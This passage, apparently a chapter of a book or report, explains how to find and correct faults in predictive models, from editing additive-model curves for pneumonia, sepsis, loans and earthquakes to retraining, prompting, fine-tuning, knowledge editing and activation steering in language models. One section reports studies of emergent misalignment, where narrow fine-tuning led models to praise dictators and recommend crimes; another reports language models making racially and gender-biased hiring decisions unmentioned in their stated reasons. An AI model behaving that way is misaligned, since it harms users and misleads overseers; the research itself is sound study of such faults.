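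The final model used 67 inputs and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 curves and 0.665 for boosted trees. The inspection therefore lowered AUC by little or nothing, although the margins of error, about 0.025 for the EBMs, are too wide to rule out a small loss. Agreeing on the criteria first was a sensible precaution, since people can usually think of a reason for or against any curve once they have seen it.

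### Suspicious shapes

A jump in a model's curve at a round number often means that people treat cases differently on either side of it. The QRISK score, for example, estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* reports that doctors prescribed statins to 9.7% of patients with a score of 19 and 18.1% of those with a score of 20. Patients with these two scores are nearly identical, so if a model's curve jumps between them, the change in treatment is the likely reason. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports jumps in the risk of death at a systolic blood pressure of 80 among pneumonia patients and at age 80 among intensive care patients.

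When a curve shows an illness as protective, treatment is usually the suspected cause. In pneumonia records from 1989, Lengerich and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Treatment can also lower the risk in one part of a curve. In three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, spanning three decades, the risk of death rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range, then falls again above 150 milliequivalents per litre. This may be because patients above that level receive more water and electrolytes, as the treatment records show. A hospital that used this curve to decide whom to treat could withhold treatment from the patients who need it most.

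Lengerich and colleagues also automated the search for such shapes. For each step in a curve, their program compares how well the curve fits the data with the jump and with that point straightened. Another test looks for places where the curve changes direction. The tests show a reader where to look, but they can't distinguish treatment effects from real jumps in risk.

Missing values produce stranger curves. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined a pneumonia model whose heart-rate curve was flat between 38 and 125 beats a minute. The model added 0.22 to the log-odds of death across that range, although it includes normal heart rates. The data contained no patients in the range. For 91% of patients, the file gave a heart rate of 0, apparently because staff had assumed it was normal and not recorded it. The model had learned a low risk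 (−0.04) for a heart rate of 0 and had filled the gap between dangerously slow and fast heart rates with a high risk.

This does no harm as long as the hospital keeps entering normal heart rates as 0. But if a new system starts to record the true rates, the predicted odds of death for every patient with a normal pulse will be about 30% too high. Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by lowering it across the whole normal range to its level at 0. Earlier users of the data hadn't noticed the fault, and Chen and colleagues expect other kinds of model to learn it too.

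Curves also fluctuate where data are sparse. In a sepsis model that physicians later edited, predicted risk fell as children's blood pressure dropped far below normal, as if very low pressure were safe. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a systolic pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age. In a group that small, a few unusual children or faulty readings can move the curve up or down.

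A curve's shape alone doesn't prove its cause, so someone has to look at the cases behind it. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, trained an EBM to find overshooting tops in satellite images. These are bubbling domes that rise above a thunderstorm's flat anvil cloud and often come with severe weather. The model's curve for brightness had a spike at low values, which the researchers first guessed came from shadows cast by the tops. But the dark pixels in the training images turned out to be small, low clouds and other dark areas, never an anvil cloud. Because the pixels weren't the tops' shadows, the researchers removed the spike by flattening it to its lowest value.

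### Choosing an edit

There are four basic edits. Deleting sets part of a curve to zero, flattening copies the value from one end of a range across it, and interpolating draws a straight line between two points. The fourth pools neighbouring values until the range is monotonic. In the loan model, the fourth income band has a contribution of −0.1, out of line with −0.5 for the third band and −0.4 for the fifth. The four edits give different results for an applicant in that band with a missed payment:

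| Edit | Contribution of the fourth band | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 45.0% |
| Delete | 0 | 47.5% |
| Flatten to the third band's value | −0.5 | 35.4% |
| Interpolate between the third and fifth bands | −0.45 | 36.6% |
| Make the top three bands monotonic | −0.42 | 37.3% |

Deletion is the wrong choice here because it sets the term's contribution to zero, roughly that of an average applicant, which raises a risk estimate that was already too high. Deletion suits terms that shouldn't affect the decision at all. The other three edits all get the applicant the loan, but pooling also changes the third and fifth bands, while flattening and interpolation change only the faulty one.

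Contributions are in log-odds, so it is hard to guess how much an edit will change a patient's risk. Suppose a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 10%, and the asthma term contributes −0.3. The odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Deleting the term multiplies them by e^0.3, which raises the risk to 13%. If a doctor instead sets the term to +0.3, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, the odds rise by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.82, to 0.202, which is a risk of about 17%. The records don't support +0.3 over +0.1 or +0.6, so the number is only the doctor's estimate. Deletion is the more cautious edit, although it probably leaves the risk too low.

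An edit can also shift the average prediction. Each term in an EBM averages zero over the training cases, so deleting a whole term leaves the average score unchanged, but changing part of a term usually shifts it. If 10% of patients have asthma, raising their contribution by 0.6 raises the average score by 0.06. An analyst could recalibrate by lowering the intercept until the average prediction matches the recorded deaths again, but this would lower the predicted risk of everyone without asthma. It would also be a mistake, because fewer asthmatic patients died than would have without intensive care. Recalibration makes sense when the recorded outcomes are right on average and the edit has moved the predictions away from them.

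An analyst can also use the Rashomon-set method of Zhong and colleagues to request a new curve instead of editing one by hand, but this slightly changes the curves for other inputs as a side effect.

### Physicians and data scientists as editors

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a free program for editing additive models in a web browser. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all cases, for those in the selected part of the curve, and for any group the user chooses, such as women. It also lists the inputs on which the affected cases differ most from the rest, so the user can see who the edit affects. The program saves every edit with a time and a message, and the user has to confirm all the edits before saving the model.

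A physician on the team used it to edit the sepsis model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model predicts which children will receive treatment for it, based on 26,564 patients at a large hospital. The physician discussed each edit with three researchers on a video call. These were some of them:

| Curve | Odd shape | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Higher risk at 96°F than at 95°F | Interpolate from 95 to 96.5°F |
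| Temperature | A dip in risk between 103 and 104°F | Flatten |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls when breathing is very slow | Flatten |
| Breathing rate | Risk wobbles from 7 to 40 breaths a minute above normal | Make monotonic |
| Blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is very low | Flatten |

The physician suspected that the dip at 103°F came from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine would work before treating for sepsis. For fast breathing, a straight line would also have removed the wobbles, but it would have erased a level stretch between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. That stretch probably carries real information, because many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and don't need treatment for sepsis.

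The edit to blood pressure was partly a value judgement. Many of the very low readings are probably errors, so raising the predicted risk for these readings will cause some false alarms. The physician preferred false alarms to missing a child with sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit in the other direction for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm than missed cases.

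The team also edited a pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87, and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit for the oldest patients affected 28 people in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women. The edited model wrongly predicted death for two survivors among the 28, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. Overall accuracy would hardly have changed even if the edit had been a serious mistake, so accuracy within the affected group is more useful.

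Wang and colleagues then had seven data scientists try the program on a model of loan repayment. The participants rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. But they had volunteered through the website of the software that trains such models, and nobody measured whether their edits improved the loan model. The ratings suggest that people like editing models, but they are weak evidence that editing makes models safer.

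All seven people interviewed had seen curves at work that made no sense, and most dealt with them by changing the inputs, for example by dropping some. Two who worked in finance had to remove such curves because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants. One interviewee thought retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective than editing it by hand. Another worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted.

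They also disagreed about one curve. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell after 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five removed it anyway. One said that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, already covered experience. An analyst can test that claim by comparing predicted and actual repayment for people with little debt. The other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. That is a value judgement, and a lender that makes such an edit should record it as one.

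### The earthquake model

Hsiao and colleagues measured how a larger set of edits affected a model's accuracy. Their data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, of which 3,055 slid sideways by at least 0.3 metres in the 2011 earthquake. The EBM has five inputs, and therefore five curves and ten pair tables. The inputs are groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, distance to the nearest river, and slope.

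The groundwater curve lowered the risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep, because only 2 of the 21 training sites like that had slid. The table for groundwater and shaking had a similar fault. It subtracted 0.7 from the score where the water was less than 1.2 metres deep and the shaking exceeded 0.51 g, about half the acceleration of gravity. Only 2 of 35 sites there had slid. The researchers corrected the model in two stages:

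1. **Curves.** They took 100 evenly spaced points on the groundwater curve, discarded those that contradicted the physics and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest:

$$f(x) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-a(x-b)}} + d$$

Such a curve only rises or only falls, and it levels off at both ends, so extreme values can't dominate the score. They did the same for shaking. The curve for distance to the river drops sharply just beyond 0.1 kilometres. This makes sense because an open riverbank gives the ground room to slide, so they kept the drop and drew it by hand as a step.

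2. **Pair tables.** For each pair of these three inputs, they added the two new curves together and rescaled the sum to the range of the old table. They then replaced only the cells where the old and new values differed by more than 40% of that range. In the table for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells. They also tried measuring the difference as a percentage of the old value. That rule changed about as many cells, but mostly ones that had been close to zero, and it left the fault in place.

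| On the test sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed slides, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on the test sites and by 4 on a separate validation set. They corrected the predictions for 56 test sites but introduced errors at 109 others, including 78 false alarms.

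Hsiao and colleagues use site 2639 to explain the loss. It is 90 metres from the river and experienced shaking of 0.52 g, but it didn't slide. The original model gave it −3.7 for the combination of distance and shaking, and correctly predicted that it would stay in place. The edited model gave it +3.2 and wrongly predicted that it would slide. The researchers argue that the original prediction was right for the wrong reason, and again suspect a missing input such as soil type.

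This is plausible for some sites, but it doesn't justify the whole loss. The two shallow-groundwater regions held at most 56 of about 5,100 training sites, so the roughly 1,100 test sites should include about a dozen like them, but the edits changed the predictions for 165. Many of the changes probably came from the new shaking curve. The old curve peaked at 0.46 g and became strongly negative above 0.51 g, and the researchers replaced it with one that only rises. The new table cells may have made things worse, because they contain the sum of two curves that the model already adds separately, so the same effects count twice.

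Changing the intercept could have turned some false alarms into misses, but it couldn't have restored the AUC, which fell by 0.08, twice the original gap between the EBM and boosted trees. The edits removed the stated faults but had large side effects. It would have been better to first flatten the groundwater curve below 0.7 metres and correct one corner of one table, then measure the loss before changing anything else.

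### When the test data share the fault

If an edit lowers accuracy on the test data, either the edit is bad or the test data contain the same fault as the training data. The second explanation is clearly right for the asthma term, so correcting the term should lower the measured accuracy for asthmatic patients. But anyone can defend a bad edit by blaming the test data, so that explanation needs independent evidence.

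Some of that evidence can come from the same data. Before testing, the editor should write down which cases the edit will affect and roughly how much it will reduce accuracy. The result fits the explanation if predictions get worse only for asthmatic patients, but if the losses are spread over many other cases, as in Christchurch, something else is wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from data that include measurements of the suspected cause, or from data where that cause is absent. Lengerich and colleagues checked their explanation for the sodium curve against records of the treatments patients received. Engineers could test the soil at the 21 shallow-groundwater sites in Christchurch. If it is unusually firm, they should add soil type as an input, and the model might need no edit. A hospital could record the true heart rates of a few hundred patients and compare their outcomes with the edited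 curve.

The right curve also depends on where people will use the model. If firm soil protected the shallow-groundwater sites, the original curve may work better for Christchurch's next earthquake, and the edited one may work better for another city.

Mitchell and colleagues had an even harder problem, because their labels marked convection rather than the overshooting tops they wanted to find. Convection is the rising air that produces the tops, but it covers a much larger area. They used these existing labels because marking tops by hand is slow, then tried to turn a convection detector into a detector of tops by editing it. They flattened the brightness spike and changed the curve for cloud texture so that very bumpy cloud counted more strongly for a top and slightly bumpy cloud counted against one.

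The edited model found 14.4% of the pixels labelled as convection in the test images, up from 7.0%, while the share of its detections that matched a label fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. Even a perfect detector of tops would miss most of the convection, so 14.4% is a better result than it appears. For the same reason, the increase doesn't show that the model got better at finding tops. The edited model also flagged more than twice as many pixels, and lowering the original model's threshold would also have increased the share of labelled pixels it found. A fairer test would set both models to flag the same number of pixels and compare them on images that experts had labelled by hand. Even a few dozen such images would be more informative than the 10.7 million test pixels, whose labels mark convection rather than tops.

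The researchers also found that too much fine-tuning by hand made the model worse on new images, because editing can overfit a model just as training can. They recommend basing the first edits only on the training data, then checking them on validation data, and never making a major change because of a single image.

### Faults that survive an edit

Deleting the asthma term does not remove what the model learned about asthma through other inputs. The pneumonia data also record chronic lung disease, which has its own term that lowers the risk, so a patient with both conditions would still get too low a score. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining could be worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the curves for correlated inputs, which can then absorb the link between asthma and lower risk. It is usually better to keep asthma in the data during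 training, so that its own term captures most of that link, and then delete the term.

A fault removed from a curve can remain in a pair table. After Mitchell and colleagues flattened the brightness curve, the table for brightness and temperature still gave high scores to dark, cold pixels. This was useful because those pixels were often shadows near real tops. To find harmful effects that remain, an analyst can add up an input's curve and all its tables for each real case and plot the totals. Hsiao and colleagues did a similar check with SHAP and found that the contribution of shaking now rose steadily with its strength.

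Some faults are in the data and can't be fixed by editing the model. In one set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip the test for patients who are clearly breathing well. Someone had filled the gaps with the average of the other patients, 323.6, so the risk curve had a deep dip at that value. A patient with a real ratio of 323 is at elevated risk, but the model predicts low risk because most patients recorded near that value are healthy. Both groups have the same value in the data, so any prediction at that point on the curve will be wrong for one of them. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, which requires retraining the model.

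They also wrote a program that looks for unusually sharp bends in a curve at the input's average, and it flagged 4 of 13 inputs in these records. More advanced ways of filling gaps can be harder to detect. Two common methods estimated each missing P/F ratio from the patient's other measurements, but many estimates were far below the true values, which were probably near 1,000. These low estimates reduced the predicted risk over most of the range from 0 to 800, affecting far more sick patients than the dip did.

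An edit can't make up for a missing input. Certain V-shaped cloud features are as bright, cold and textured as overshooting tops, so the satellite model confuses the two. Reducing the weight of temperature or texture would also make it miss real tops. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding, as an input, the height of the tropopause, the boundary that overshooting tops break through.

Decision trees are harder to edit than additive models, because each question determines which cases reach the questions below it. Consider this tree:

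The model refuses applicants with incomes above 30,000 if their debts exceed half their income. It refuses other applicants if they have missed a payment. It lends to everyone else.

An expert thinks the income limit is too high and lowers it to 25,000. Everyone who earns between 25,000 and 30,000 is now asked about debt instead of missed payments. Some people with a missed payment will get loans, and some with a perfect record but large debts will be refused. The training algorithm chose the debt question for people with higher incomes, so it may work badly for this group. Changing a leaf affects only the people who reach it, but after a change near the root, the analyst should retrain the branches below it and read them again.

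The expert may also be wrong, or right only for a while. Lengerich and colleagues found that jumps in the risk of death at ages 50, 55 and 60 had faded over the decades in the intensive-care records, probably because treatment had changed. An edit that was right for the old records may therefore be unnecessary in a model trained on new ones. Whoever maintains the model later will need to know the reason for each edit, and one of the data scientists in the GAM Changer study said the saved history would help with the documents that auditors read. For the loan model, a record could look like this:

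> On 14 May, the credit analyst changed income band 4 from −0.1 to −0.45, with the approval of the head of lending, because the band has only 50 applicants and nobody knows of a reason for its higher risk. As a result, 12 applicants with a missed payment now qualify for a loan. No other band changes, and the intercept stays at −1.0. The change is due for review when 100 new loans in this band have run for two years.

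If borrowers in the band with a missed payment turn out to default about 45% of the time, as the original model predicted, the next analyst will know which number to restore.

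## Correcting a fault in an opaque model

A lender that finds a bump in an additive model's income curve can replace the wrong value directly. A lender using boosted trees might find the same fault by testing, if raising an applicant's income from the third band to the fourth, with nothing else changed, increases the predicted risk. That increase is spread over many leaves in many trees, so there is no single wrong number to replace.

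To make a targeted correction, someone has to locate the fault, change the model at that place, reach every affected case, leave all other cases unchanged, and check the result. All five are hard in an opaque model because one parameter usually affects many behaviours, and one behaviour depends on many parameters. Suppose a model overestimates risk for people in the fourth income band. A leaf in one of its trees might hold renters from both the fourth and fifth bands, so lowering the leaf's value would also lower the predicted risk of renters in the fifth band. Homeowners in the fourth band never reach that leaf, so their predicted risk would stay too high.

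Neural networks have the same problem, and a little algebra shows why. A layer of the network represents a case as a list of numbers, k, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get an output, v. The smallest change to W that turns this output into a corrected one, v*, is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^T}{k \cdot k}, \quad \text{which changes the output for another case } k' \text{ by} \quad (v^* - v)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

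Correcting the score for one case can also change the scores for other cases, by amounts that depend on how much their representations overlap with the first one's. Suppose a layer represents three loan applicants as (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), and a correction lowers the first applicant's score by 1 by subtracting 0.5 from both weights. This also lowers the second applicant's score by 0.5 but leaves the third's unchanged. If the third applicant's score has the same fault and the second's doesn't, the correction fails to fix the third score and wrongly changes the second.

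Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested whether overlap predicts side effects in real language models. They changed individual facts in three models and measured how far the models' outputs shifted on other facts. The rank correlation between overlap and shift ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the model, the editing method and the measure. They chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise the correlation, but the pattern held for all five editing methods. Overlap inside a model doesn't always follow subject matter, so an edit to a political fact can change an answer about music, and someone who checks only related topics may miss the worst side effects of a correction.

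### Changing the data and retraining

With tables, people usually leave the parameters alone, change what the training algorithm sees, and retrain. The simplest idea is to drop the input behind the fault. A linear model shows how this can fail. Suppose a model fitted by least squares predicts how severe a patient's pneumonia will become:

$$\text{severity} = \text{baseline} - 0.8 \times \text{asthma} + 0.1 \times \text{inhaler use}$$

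Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The slope of asthma on inhaler use is 0.6, which means that the share of people with asthma is 60 percentage points higher among inhaler users than among other patients. If the analyst drops asthma and retrains, inhaler use takes over part of its weight:

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times (-0.8) = -0.38$$

The table compares this with deleting the asthma term after training, which is possible only when someone can read the model. The table leaves out the baseline, which also shifts when the model is retrained.

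| Patient | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Asthma dropped, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, uses an inhaler | −0.70 | +0.10 | −0.38 |
| Asthma, no inhaler | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| No asthma, uses an inhaler | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.38 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asthmatic patients who use an inhaler still get a score that is too low, and now so do people who use one for another lung disease. Anyone can see the −0.38 weight on inhaler use in a linear model, but in an opaque model with 46 inputs, a dozen correlated inputs could each take over a little of the asthma effect, and the influence of each might change too little for a tester to notice.

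A monotonicity constraint that stops asthma from lowering the prediction gives the same −0.38, because the best weight left for asthma is 0.

Dropping the asthmatic patients from the data works better than dropping the input. Among the remaining patients only inhaler use varies, so it gets the correct weight of 0.1, and the model treats an asthmatic patient like anyone else with the same measurements. However, the model can't learn anything else from the dropped patients' records. The hospital also has to know which patients have asthma, because those with unrecorded asthma stay in the data.

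Another option is to keep asthma in the data during training and then enter "no" for every patient when the model is used. In the linear example, this has the same effect as deleting the term. With boosted trees, the effect is less certain because an asthmatic patient will follow branches that the algorithm fitted to people without asthma.

Relabelling means changing the recorded outcomes. Doctors could mark some of the surviving asthmatic patients as deaths, on the grounds that they would have died without intensive care, but they would have to guess which ones. Relabelling is better suited to recording errors. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training case counted for less, can help find these errors. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a 2017 study in which Koh and Liang used them to detect mislabelled cases and improve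 accuracy. Influence functions are less useful for the asthma fault, because the patients' outcomes were recorded correctly.

Reweighting makes some cases count more than others in training. Amsterdam used it on a model for detecting welfare fraud. Suppose 5 of 100 asthmatic patients died, compared with 11% of patients overall. Counting each asthmatic patient who died as 2.35 patients raises the weighted death rate for asthmatics to 11%. But those five patients then have a large influence on what the model learns about asthma. If four of them happened to be smokers, the model may learn that asthma is dangerous mainly for smokers.

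All these remedies except the fixed "no" involve retraining the whole model, which can change predictions that have nothing to do with the fault. Training usually involves some randomness, so even two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. An analyst can measure this variation by retraining on the unchanged data with a different random seed. If that alone changes 2% of loan decisions, and the corrected model changes 2.2% of decisions outside the affected group, the correction probably has few side effects. Applicants whose decisions changed may still want an explanation.

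### Instructions to a language model

The easiest way to correct a language model is to tell it what to do. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, anyone can withdraw it, and it works on models whose weights are secret. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well instructions prevent discrimination in hiring. They took 111 real CVs of people in information technology, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and had language models decide whom to interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of principles.

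In a simple version of the test, the warnings seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

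Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the prompt also specified the top 10%. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they don't seem to explain the direction of the gap. Race and gender never appeared in the models' stated reasons, even for 63 CVs where changing the name had changed the decision.

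Hiding the names doesn't solve the problem either. On anonymised CVs, the models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The college is a proxy for race, as the inhaler is for asthma. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. But an employer can't assume that a warning that worked in someone else's prompt will work in its own.

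### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as a few thousand applications with the right decisions. A variant for neural networks also trains on corrected explanations. Fine-tuning can change behaviour that instructions don't change. But it adjusts many weights at once, and the basic method doesn't confine the change to cases like the examples.

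One surprising side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

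That contrast suggests that the model learns something about the sort of person who would write such code, and then answers other questions as that person would. Nadaf looked for evidence of this inside a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. Before any fine-tuning, the model already represented the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one in a similar way across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared representation during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Blocking a random representation of the same size had no effect. Three attempts to remove the tendency after fine-tuning, by editing the weights, failed. The explanation is still tentative because these results come from one model, and in that model the security-course version of the code did not produce fewer misaligned answers than the original.

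Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the problem is less common than it seemed and often avoidable. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models were significantly more misaligned than their copies in both runs, and three others were in one run. The affected models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned, so the researchers saved each model at intervals and picked the last version with no significant misalignment. This version had at least 90% of the coding skill in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. OpenAI's customers can't save GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, but training it in much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

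This is more reassuring for people who fine-tune small models than for those who fine-tune large ones. The three open models with more than 200 billion parameters all became misaligned in at least one run, and so did GPT-4o. The subject of the training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same number of models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the skill. They suggest early stopping fails here because the advice is so close in subject to their test questions about harm and safety. A lender that trains a model on its past decisions may unintentionally include some unlawful ones, and neither study tested what a model learns from a mixture of lawful and unlawful decisions.

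The comparison with secure-code copies also does not measure any damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%. Anyone who corrects a model by fine-tuning should therefore compare the result with the original, on questions far from the subject of the correction as well as close to it.

### Editing one fact at a time

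Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights to alter a chosen fact without full retraining, so it looks like the closest equivalent to changing one entry in a table. Suppose a language model that advises on business loans has learned that one company owns another, and the owner has since sold it. After the edit, the model should give the new owner's name however someone phrases the question. Its answers should also reflect what follows from the sale, such as whose accounts the lender needs to see.

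Many methods use the algebra at the start of this section. ROME picks a layer that matters for recalling facts and takes its representation of the subject as k. It then calculates the output v* that would make the model give the new answer, and changes the weights so that k maps to v*. MEMIT does this for many facts at once, across several layers. AlphaEdit also limits the change to directions orthogonal to the representations of a sample of existing facts.

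Researchers had reported success rates of about 96% for such methods. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this came from lenient testing. The usual tests supplied the correct words so far while the model was answering, and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. The researchers built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, QAEdit, edited models to correct the ones they got wrong, and let them answer freely. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have ignored the second part. These are the success rates for one model, Llama 2 7B:

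| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| WISE, which stores edits in an added memory | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

When the researchers rephrased the question, ROME's success rate fell further, to 0.41. Single edits did little harm to unrelated answers, but after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT had practically destroyed the model. The fine-tuned model still gave the new answer about half the time, but it scored only 0.07 for preserving unrelated answers.

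Facts that follow from an edit are even harder to correct. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has been updated with a new American president but still names the previous president's wife as first lady. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested the logical consequences of 100 edits about well-known subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit got 21% of these consequences right, and those edited with MEMIT got 19%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 19% and 6% for MEMIT on two models. These figures may be somewhat too low, because some of the questions also depend on other facts that may be missing from the model.

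Dong and colleagues made the opaque model easier to correct by using explicit logical rules to work out the consequences of each edit outside the model. They collected the rules from a public database (for example, that the first lady is the president's spouse), used them to list the other facts that should change, and edited those as well. MEMIT's score on implied facts rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

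Park and colleagues also explain why edits spread. Part of a model's representation of a subject is shared by many subjects, such as the part that marks it as a proper noun. These shared parts accounted for 68% of the effect of MEMIT's edits, and 81% of AlphaEdit's, on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. Their method, SUIT, removes the shared part from k before calculating the edit, which reduced the figure to 2%.

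This helped a great deal after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, when SUIT had preserved 74% of the neighbouring facts and AlphaEdit 31%. After 5,000 edits, SUIT had preserved only 20% and AlphaEdit 13%. Removing the common part doesn't remove every overlap. In the example of the three applicants, the common part is the first number, which is 1 for all of them. A correction that uses only the second number leaves the second applicant's score unchanged but still raises the third applicant's score by 1.

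These tests used models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and the same percentages may not apply to the largest models. A lender can usually solve the problem more simply by putting the current fact in the prompt or in a database that the model uses. Yang and colleagues didn't test such methods but acknowledge that they may produce better answers than editing the weights does. These methods also leave a record that people can read and change.

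### A correction that worked

Karvonen and Marks did find a way to correct the hiring fault. It leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model reads a CV. The method has four steps:

1. Run a set of short, artificial scenarios through the model in versions that differ only in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
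2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction u of length 1. Activations along this direction differ by race.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move every activation v to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the activations average 3 along this direction for one group and 1 for the other. The midpoint is 2, so every candidate gets a value of 2, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for gender too.

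In the four open models, the gaps fell to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. The same correction worked with different companies and with the rule about the top 10%. It also reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges, even though the artificial scenarios signalled race in other ways. The correction, unlike the warnings, therefore worked in cases that nobody had listed in advance.

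The side effects were mostly small. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. A cruder version, which set the value along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The average acceptance rate can also stay the same while individual decisions change, for example if ten people gain an interview and ten others lose one, so an employer should count the changed decisions as well.

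This is the strongest evidence here that people can correct an opaque model without understanding most of it, but the conditions were favourable. The correction required access to the weights, so the researchers could correct only the open models, and nobody knows whether it would have worked on the three commercial ones. They also knew what the fault was and could measure it by changing names. And a user can easily isolate race and gender by writing two versions of a scenario that differ in nothing else.

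The correction also suits only faults in which a factor should have no influence on the decision. Asthma should raise the risk that a pneumonia model predicts, but the faulty model treats it as protective. Moving every patient to the midpoint between asthmatic and non-asthmatic would remove that error, but it would also stop the model from recognising a real danger. The bump in the fourth income band is even harder to correct, since a language model may have no separate representation of earning slightly more than the third band.

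Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan earlier removed representations of race from two smaller models. The removal reduced bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than methods based on their internals. They describe surgical corrections of this kind as "not yet fully practical". The hiring result is therefore a good reason to try the method on a fault of the same type, but not to expect it to work in general.

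### Readable neurons

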